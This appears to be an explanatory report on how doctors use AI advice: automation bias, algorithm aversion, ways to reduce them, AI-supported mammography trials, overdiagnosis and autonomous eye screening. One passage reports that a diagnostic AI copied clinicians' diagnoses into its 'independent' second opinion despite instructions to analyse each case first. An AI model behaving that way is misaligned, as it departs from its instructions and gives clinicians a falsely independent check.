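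People who rarely switch to an AI's answer can still switch in the wrong cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They switched to the AI's answer in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those changes were for the worse and 29 for the better. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

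Inexperienced readers are usually the easiest to mislead. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the software wrongly flagged a harmless vessel, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, also found that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice. However, self-confident users may also ignore correct advice.

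### Rejecting good advice

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from ear images and initially disagreed with the AI in 499. They accepted its answer in 395 of those cases and were right in 96% of them. In the 104 cases where they rejected its answer, they were right in only 32%. Professors of otology accepted the AI's answer less often than junior doctors did (66% against about 80%), but even they were right in only 42% of the cases where they rejected it.

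Dermatologists may be even more reluctant to follow advice. In a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, cited in the pilot study of nurses, 223 dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice but mostly stuck to their own judgement.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave this reluctance its usual name in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five experiments, they asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, on matters such as how well MBA students would do on their course. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform the human. They seem to have tolerated the human's mistakes more readily than the model's.

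A 2024 statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns of both automation bias (trusting AI too much) and algorithm aversion (trusting it too little). It is unclear whether seeing an AI make mistakes makes doctors trust it less in daily work. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed rejected fewer of their software's findings in the second year than at the start, although by then they had surely seen it make mistakes.

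Dietvorst's participants could see exactly how far off each forecast was, but doctors have to judge an AI's advice by how patients fare, and some patients recover after the wrong treatment. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had an AI wrongly classify fictitious patients as either highly sensitive or barely sensitive to a medicine. Physicians then treated a series of these patients and saw outcomes showing that all were equally sensitive, but they struggled to learn this. So people may lose too much trust in an AI after an obvious mistake, but lose none over a bias that shows up only across many patients.

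### Does control improve accuracy?

People accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can change its output. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), participants could earn money by forecasting students' test scores. They were much more likely to choose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference to that choice. They were also more satisfied with the process when they could make adjustments.

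Their forecasts also improved, mainly because the chance to adjust the algorithm led more of them to use it, and it forecast better than they did. A hospital could be just as accurate, or more so, by using such an algorithm's output unchanged, if its staff would accept that.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines software that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When tested on the records of 6,928 patients, the software's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. But on two of four measures of complexity, that advantage disappeared in the complex cases, where doctors say they most want help.

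The researchers then gave 228 critical-care physicians six complex cases. Each physician worked on one case unaided, for comparison. A panel of five experts had already scored every possible treatment.

| Advice | Physicians' decisions that were optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Does not apply |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
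| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation but made the final decision were far more accurate than they would have been by always following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as slightly more fluid or a lower dose, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than treatments that differed more from the recommendation. The advice may also have improved on unaided judgement, but the 9-point gain could be due to chance.

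Neither of the less prescriptive formats protected physicians from bad advice, though the researchers had expected both to do so by making physicians think for themselves. Some physicians found it confusing to be given several competing options. A few said a single recommendation had made them look at the patient again, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me".

Adjusting the output therefore makes sense when the person has information the algorithm lacks, or when the algorithm's advice is nearly right. It is harder to do in a yes-or-no task. A radiologist either recalls a woman for more tests or doesn't, so the only way to adjust the AI's verdict is to overrule it.

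### What patients say and what they choose

In these studies, patients are warier of AI than the average doctor is, at least when researchers ask them about it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice, telling some it came from a doctor, some from an AI, and others from a doctor using AI. People who believed an AI was involved, even alongside a doctor, rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and said they would be less willing to follow it.

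Yet patients strongly prefer a doctor using AI to AI alone. Ozkara and colleagues (2025) surveyed 518 US patients who had come for a screening mammogram. About 71% wanted AI as a second reader alongside a radiologist, and fewer than 5% were comfortable with AI reading the mammogram alone. This is compatible with Reis's finding, because Reis's participants compared a doctor who used AI with one who didn't, and a second reader sounds like an extra check rather than a substitute.

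When asked to choose, many people seem willing to let a machine read their scan alone in exchange for a better diagnosis, though few may like the idea. In Robertson, Woods and colleagues' *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), people imagined that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea and picked either an AI clinic or a human specialist. After weighting the 2,675 responses to match the US population, the researchers found that 47% chose the AI. People chose it more often if their family doctor explained that it was more accurate.

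These choices were still imaginary, but *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a 2026 online survey in the United States, indicates that some patients already act on AI advice. Of the 524 respondents who remembered discussing information from an AI with their doctor, 58% described the doctor's reaction as collaborative or positive. The survey used a convenience sample of people who mostly answered on their phones, so they were probably keener on technology than most patients. Consulting a chatbot before seeing a doctor is also a much smaller commitment than letting software decide whether you have cancer.

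### Judging first

Many radiologists recommend reading an image before looking at the AI's output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane, who led the Italian study, calls this the easiest protection available. His own data give it little support. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first and in 33.9% when they had already formed an opinion. Even that small difference may overstate the benefit of judging first, because some of the radiologists who saw the advice first would have made the same mistake without it, whereas the second figure counts only those who gave up a correct answer.

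In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of 70 clinicians by Everett and colleagues, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged the case themselves first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

In that trial, clinicians who judged first pasted their diagnoses into the AI, which unexpectedly tended to copy them. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, all three of the clinician's diagnoses reappeared in the AI's output in 48% of sampled cases. When the AI went first, its output fully overlapped with clinicians' initial diagnoses in only 3%. The developers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's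 answer, but this did not prevent the copying. The AI's second opinion would be more useful if it did not receive the clinician's diagnoses.

Recording what doctors think before they see the AI's advice is still useful. Without that record, a hospital can't tell which errors the AI caused and which it failed to prevent.

### Confidence ratings and warnings

Dratsch suggested that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias, according to the Radiological Society of North America. This is unlikely to be enough on its own. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw probabilities and misused them, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from displaying an AI's confidence in the experiments they pooled.

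A randomised trial from 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had more success. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9).

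The traffic light showed how three language models from other families rated ChatGPT's recommendation, not how confident ChatGPT was in it. This independent check may explain why the trial succeeded where ordinary confidence ratings had not, though the benchmark figure may also have contributed, since the researchers didn't test it separately from the traffic light. The check may work less well in practice, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has planted but may share the errors that a model makes by itself.

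A simple warning can reduce the errors people make when AI advice is wrong, and its wording matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment from 2026, people sorted tissue samples by the proportion of dark and light cells, with help from an AI that erred on one kind of sample. On those samples, people told that the AI was 20% wrong made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for people told that it was 80% correct and 29% for people told nothing. The warning didn't make people reject correct advice. But the task was easy, and anyone could check the answer by looking. A warning can't help a doctor who can't tell whether the advice is wrong.

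### Explanations

In medical imaging, the most common way to explain an AI's answer is a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the regions that most influenced it. In theory, a doctor who sees that the AI relied on something irrelevant will discount its answer. Jabbour and colleagues tested this. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some of their heatmaps highlighted low bone density, which suggests old age rather than pneumonia. Biased models still lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points when heatmaps were shown, compared with 11.3 when they weren't, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

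Heatmaps added little to good AI advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap.

The Italian study is the exception. Heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice, from 36.1% to 17.8% when the advice came first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. However, all six radiologists read the same 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps. Before they saw the heatmaps, they had spent a session with an AI that was wrong at least 30% of the time, so they may have learned to doubt it. Pesapane himself now warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong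 answer more convincing.

Written sources can have that effect too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians were much less likely to resist wrong advice when they thought a citation supported it. That finding rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Still, no source could really have supported a wrong answer, so the physicians had probably seen a passage about the disease the AI named and taken it as evidence that the patient had it.

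An explanation helps only if a doctor can use it to tell right advice from wrong. A heatmap over the correct part of the lung looks the same whether the AI's conclusion is right or wrong, so it mostly gives the doctor another reason to agree.

### Withholding weak advice

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did worse when the AI gave a middling probability, so a hospital could show only the confident predictions. The software in PRAIM, the German screening study, did something somewhat similar by tagging only examinations at its two extremes. But the study compared radiologists who had the whole system with radiologists without it, so it doesn't show whether leaving the uncertain cases untagged helped.

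The study of physicians and citations also left out weak advice, as a by-product of its design. The software had found enough evidence to answer only 2,207 of 4,855 dermatology questions. The researchers chose the physicians' questions from those 2,207, so no group saw weaker answers for comparison.

Hiding weak advice can also mislead readers, who may take a missing mark to mean that the image is normal. The screen would have to distinguish "nothing found" from "too uncertain to say". A strict filter would also have hidden many of the single recommendations in the sepsis experiment, which were optimal less than a third of the time. Yet the physicians who saw them did at least as well as those who had no advice.

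## What happens when AI chooses how closely a mammogram is read?

AI can set how many radiologists read a mammogram while a radiologist still decides the result. In a large Swedish trial of this arrangement, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial ruled out a large increase in interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, but did not show a decrease. Nobody yet knows how many of the extra cancers would ever have harmed the women who had them.

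The software decides how many radiologists read each mammogram, because its score sets the number without anyone's approval. It only advises on the diagnosis, since a radiologist looks at every image and can recall any woman. This is less risky than automatic clearance, because if the software scores a cancer too low, one radiologist still reads the image instead of two.

### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

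The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations got each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software marked suspicious areas, and radiologists switched on the marks after first looking at the plain image. The software added an extra flag to the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist reading alone could take a difficult case to a consensus meeting.

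The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the results. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

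| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

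The threshold largely determines the saving in readings. About 92% of examinations in the AI group had one reading instead of two, which alone would cut readings by 46%. Counting consensus meetings, which were about equally common in both groups, lowers the figure to 44%. Nobody measured reading times in MASAI, but the saving in time was probably smaller, because most of the readings avoided were second readings of low-scoring images, which are quick. In PRAIM, the German study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others.

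An early analysis of the first 80,000 women shows where radiologists in the AI group found the cancers:

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The table suggests that a second reader would have found little among the low scores, but it counts only cancers that somebody found. In earlier studies of the same software version, which Lång and colleagues cite, 87–90% of cancers found at screening had a score of 10, compared with 45% of interval cancers. So more than half of the cancers that screening misses may be in images that get a single reader under this scheme. A second reader could not have caught most of them, because only about 20–30% of interval cancers look highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

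### Did interval cancers become rarer?

Interval cancers usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so the researchers made them the trial's main outcome. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The widely reported "12% fewer" comes from these counts.

The researchers designed the trial as a *non-inferiority* test, to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse. In such a test, researchers decide in advance how much worse a result they would accept, then check whether the data rule out anything beyond that limit. Lång and colleagues set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, after weighing the cancers against the reading that the method would save. At the control group's rate, that would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

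The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the 1.20 limit, so AI-supported reading passed. But the interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 41% of the time. Relative to the control group's 93 interval cancers, that range runs from about 33 fewer to 17 more with AI-supported reading.

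An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the trial's reduction non-significant. Some of the coverage missed this. In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, Hall (2026) introduces the trial as having found "significant decreases".

Interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes fell more, from 59 to 43. That drop would matter more than the change in the total if it were real, but a rough confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08, so it could also be due to chance.

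The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant. However, the researchers calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers raises it even if the extra cancers would never have caused harm. If the AI group had still had 93 interval cancers alongside the 338 found at screening, its sensitivity would have been 338 / 431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if AI had prevented no interval cancers.

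### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM included 461,818 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and five manufacturers' X-ray machines. Two radiologists read every examination, so the AI could affect how closely they looked but not how many looked. Radiologists spent less time on examinations labelled "normal" and more on those with a safety-net alert, which prompted them to reconsider a suspicious image. The median reading time for examinations with an alert was 99 seconds.

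Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for the software's maker, Vara, put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI viewer. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

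The adjustment matters because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, rather than having it assigned at random. They could see the "normal" label in the worklist before choosing. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. This left more of the suspicious examinations in the control group. Without the adjustment, that would make AI look worse at finding cancer than it was.

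To correct for this, the researchers estimated how likely each examination was to be in the AI group, given its label and its pair of radiologists. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, and little weight to those that were almost certain to be in one of them.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
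| Cancers per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The weighting more than doubled the gap in cancers detected, and it changed the recall rate with AI from clearly higher than the rate without it to slightly lower. The recall rates presumably changed so much because radiologists who recall many women also used the AI more. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with other methods of adjustment. When they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, the apparent benefit disappeared, as it should.

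That is reassuring, but the weights accounted only for the radiologists and whether the software had labelled the examination "normal". If radiologists glanced at an image before choosing their software, the groups could still differ in ways the weighting missed. The control group also had some exposure to AI, because some of its radiologists had already seen that an image lacked the "normal" label.

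Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled "normal". Radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group and recalled 15% fewer women. This calculation assumes radiologists would read the remaining images just as they did in the study. Vara now has a certificate for software that reports "normal" mammograms without a radiologist.

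### What caused the gain?

The 76 extra cancers found in MASAI must have a cause other than better allocation of readers, such as the marks, the scores or the extra time that radiologists may have spent on images they knew to be risky. Images with a score of 10 had two readers, as they would have had in the control group, and nearly all the others had one instead of two. Better allocation can, however, explain why radiologists lost so few cancers while doing so much less reading.

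PRAIM provides the most direct evidence for marks. Radiologists found 204 cancers after first judging the images unsuspicious and then accepting a safety-net alert. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the whole adjusted gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues consider that all 204 would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some.

In two other studies, radiologists found more cancers with AI support while the number of readers stayed the same. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which two radiologists read every image with AI support and found 8.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with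 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years. The Spanish comparison is weaker because other things may have changed between the two periods.

Knowing the score could also help by changing what radiologists expect to find. A radiologist who expects women to be healthy may miss cancers, just as airport screeners miss more threats when threats are rare. Among MASAI's first 80,000 women, screening found cancer in about one in 160 of those in the AI group, but in one in 14 of those with a score of 10. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They hoped that radiologists would miss fewer cancers in women with high scores and raise fewer false alarms for women with low ones.

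The results fit that idea but don't prove it. Detection rose while false alarms stayed level overall. If radiologists had simply become more willing to recall women, false alarms would have risen too. Higher sensitivity at the same specificity raises d′ from about 2.8 to 3.0, whereas the older computer-aided detection left it unchanged. But better marks on the images could produce the same pattern.

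In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång says the team is running the software on the control group's images to compare how radiologists did at each level of risk, which should help explain any differences between the groups. Images scoring 1 to 7 had no marks, so any change there must come from knowing the score or from reading without a second radiologist. For scores of 8 and above, radiologists had both scores and marks, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

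The gain also grew during the trial, from 20% in the first 80,000 women to 29% overall. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI and perhaps trusting it more. The figures imply that among the last 26,000 women, radiologists found about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without. Part of the growth therefore came from a lower detection rate in the control group, which learning to use the AI doesn't explain. Chance may account for much of the growth.

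### AI as one of two readers

A hospital can also keep double reading and let AI replace one of the radiologists. Dembrower and colleagues tested this in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI read each woman's images independently. If any of the three flagged an image, it went to a consensus meeting of radiologists, who decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then count what each combination of first readers would have found. Healthcare in Europe gives the numbers:

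| First readers | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI only | 861 | 246 |

One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. Here the AI's alarm works like automatic referral, because a case it flags goes to the consensus meeting even if the radiologist saw nothing. The AI can't clear a case on its own unless it is the only first reader. Even then, radiologists decide which of the flagged women to recall.

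Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found with the help of AI* (2023) describes one radiologist "supported by AI", but the radiologist read the mammograms without seeing the AI's result. Hernström and colleagues note that ScreenTrustCAD and a Hungarian study found only 4–5% more cancers, a much smaller gain than in MASAI. They suggest that MASAI may have done better because its radiologists had the AI's information while reading, but also note that the studies used different software.

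Every image in ScreenTrustCAD still had two human readers, so the study also could not show whether radiologists read differently when the only other reader is AI. The hospital has since replaced one human reader with AI in routine screening.

The value of an AI reader also depends on the people who settle disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening including arbitration* (2026) used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two British centres. Twenty-two readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. With AI replacing the second reader, both sensitivity and specificity were non-inferior, with a margin of 5%. The arbitrators rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers surfaced later. Airport screeners similarly cancel true alarms on bombs they don't recognise.

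The same may have happened in MASAI. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women flagged as extra high risk, though they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling the other 400 would have increased recalls by 36%. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need the final say. Whether the radiologists were right depends on how many of those 400 women were later found to have cancer. Lång's team is reviewing the interval cancers to find out which were visible in retrospect.

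Gains have been larger in simulations on old images. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replacing the second reader with Google's AI increased detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. When the researchers ran the software on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they had to recalibrate its threshold.

### Overdiagnosis

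*Overdiagnosis* means finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble in the woman's lifetime, so treating it can only harm her. The worry is greatest for *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and in some women never will.

Screening in MASAI found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared over the next two years. If the AI had mainly caught cancers that were about to cause symptoms, the drop in interval cancers should be much closer to 76. The other 65 or so might have been found at the next screening, years later, or never. This reasoning is rough because the difference in interval cancers is so uncertain.

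Radiologists in the AI group found 68 in situ cancers, compared with 45 in the control group. The published totals imply 7 in situ interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) with AI and 4 without, so the extra detection was not followed by fewer interval cancers of this type. However, in situ cancers rarely cause symptoms, so few would appear between screenings anyway. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* points to a similar pattern for luminal A cancers, an invasive type with a better prognosis.

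Hernström and colleagues reply that the AI did not increase detection of low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless. Each group had three. Of the 21 extra in situ cancers in the AI group, 12 were high-grade and likely to become invasive. The AI group also had 53 more invasive cancers, including 21 of more aggressive subtypes. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel also thinks that finding the extra cancers suggests a real benefit. The reply is convincing for some of the extra cancers, but 33 of the 53 invasive ones were of the lowest grade.

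PRAIM gives more reason for concern. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounts for more than half of the total gain. Detection of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be chance. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that some of the in situ cancers would otherwise have become invasive before anyone found them, and that two to three years of follow-up are needed to tell.

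Lång and colleagues cite a study in which in situ cancers rose by 34% after clinics introduced computer-aided detection, with no matching rise in invasive cancers. They suspect that newer AI may still be too sensitive to calcifications, the specks of calcium that often reveal in situ cancers.

The next screening round will help to distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. When a more sensitive method is first used, it finds some cancers that would otherwise have been found in the next round, so the number found should then fall. If the number stays high over several rounds and advanced cancers do not decline, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation. MASAI's researchers plan to follow the women through the next round.

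### One product, one country, no deaths

MASAI tested one AI product with one make of X-ray machine, and all the radiologists worked at the same centre. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez says that most of them were fairly experienced. The radiologists recalled only about 2% of women, which is low by international standards, so programmes that recall more might see a different balance of benefits and false alarms.

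Lång and colleagues expect differences between AI systems to matter less than differences between radiologists, and they have stored the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run newer software on them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian study, found that a newer version of one AI model gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to no more of the interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). In a scheme like MASAI's, that update would send two readers more of the cancers that radiologists already find, but no more of the ones they miss.

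PRAIM covered more sites and machines but also used a single company's product. The company, Vara, updated the AI models three times during the study, so the results are an average over several versions.

Results from Denmark suggest that the benefits are not limited to one place. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cancer detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and radiologists had a third less reading to do. These figures don't come from a randomised trial, so other changes in the programme may have contributed.

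None of these studies has shown that AI-supported screening saves lives. MASAI used interval cancers as a substitute for deaths, which would take far longer to count. The number of cancers found is an even weaker substitute. Lång and colleagues note that tomosynthesis, a form of three-dimensional mammography, finds more cancers than ordinary screening but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. ScienceBlog reports that further randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

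The evidence so far also comes from radiologists who were new to the software. Lång and colleagues warn that if studies keep finding AI safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much. At MASAI's rates, a radiologist who read 5,000 images with scores of 1 to 7 in a year would find about one cancer, and there would be no second reader to notice if they stopped looking carefully.

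## Where does medical AI decide without a doctor?

Regulators let a few AI systems give patients a result that no doctor has checked. One analyses photographs of the retina in US clinics and either refers people with diabetes to an eye specialist or clears them for a year. Two European systems can only clear patients, one by reporting normal chest X-rays and the other by reporting normal mammograms. But few Americans with diabetes have had the eye test, and no breast-screening programme appears to have let software report mammograms alone.

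| System | What it decides alone | What goes to a person | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore | Whether an adult with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist | Patients it refers, and patients whose photographs it can't read | United States, 2018 |
| ChestLink | That a chest X-ray is normal | All other X-rays | Europe, 2022 |
| Vara | That a screening mammogram is clearly normal | All other mammograms | Europe, 2026 |

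### Eye screening for people with diabetes

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best when it starts early. IDx-DR looks for the disease in two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks that the photographs are good enough, others look for signs such as small haemorrhages, and a last one combines these into a single answer. According to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*, the patient needs a referral to an eye specialist if the software detects "more than mild" retinopathy, and should have another test in 12 months if it doesn't.

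Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. Expert readers then graded wider, better images of the same eyes. These are the results for the 819 people with a usable answer from both:

| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Total |
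|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Cleared | 25 | 556 | 581 |

After adjusting for the extra people with high blood sugar they had recruited, the researchers estimated that the software detected 87.2% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. About 1 in 23 of the people it cleared had the disease. In PRAIM, doctors found cancer in about 1 in 7,700 of the mammograms tagged "normal".

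The eye test's error rate is easier to accept because doctors usually get a second chance to catch retinopathy. The software caught 37 of the 38 cases that appeared sight-threatening in the photographs, so nearly all the people it missed had milder disease that the next year's test could still find. Relying on doctors alone also misses many cases. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, and in earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found between 33% and 73% of cases.

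*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a randomised trial of young people with diabetes. Everyone offered an AI test at their diabetes appointment completed it, while only 22% of those who got an ordinary referral had their eyes examined. Of the people with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw an eye-care provider.

A rough calculation shows how much attendance matters. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. If half of those 200 see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% of cases, 73 get a diagnosis. If all 200 have the AI test at a routine appointment, the software refers 174, and about 111 reach a specialist if 64% follow through. Even a test less accurate than the specialist could find more disease if half the patients never see the specialist.

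Later studies report different levels of accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of IDX-DR for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Agarwal, Bushi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 13 studies with 13,233 participants and found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 91%. But *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reviews a Dutch study in which sensitivity was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. The software and the patients were the same, so the difference came from how the experts separated mild disease from disease that needs a referral.

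Many patients may get no result. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not photograph 92 of them, and the software rejected the photographs of another 228, leaving 63% with a result. When the software disagreed with an ophthalmologist, it usually rated the disease as too severe, which is the safer error. It rated it as too mild in 4.8% of the patients with a result.

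The hospital made the test harder than it had been in the American trial. It used no drops to widen patients' pupils, which nearly a quarter of the trial's participants had needed, and staff could not retake photographs that the software rejected. With practice, one medical student went from having 47% of photographs rejected on the first day to none on the fourth. Still, the patients without a result were on average about 15 years older than those with one, and often had cataracts or small pupils. These patients need an eye doctor anyway, so the test saves the least work among older people with other eye problems.

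The FDA has cleared three AI systems that detect diabetic retinopathy without a doctor, and the manufacturer of one, IDx-DR, reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. But *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of US patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023, even though a billing code for it had existed since 2021.

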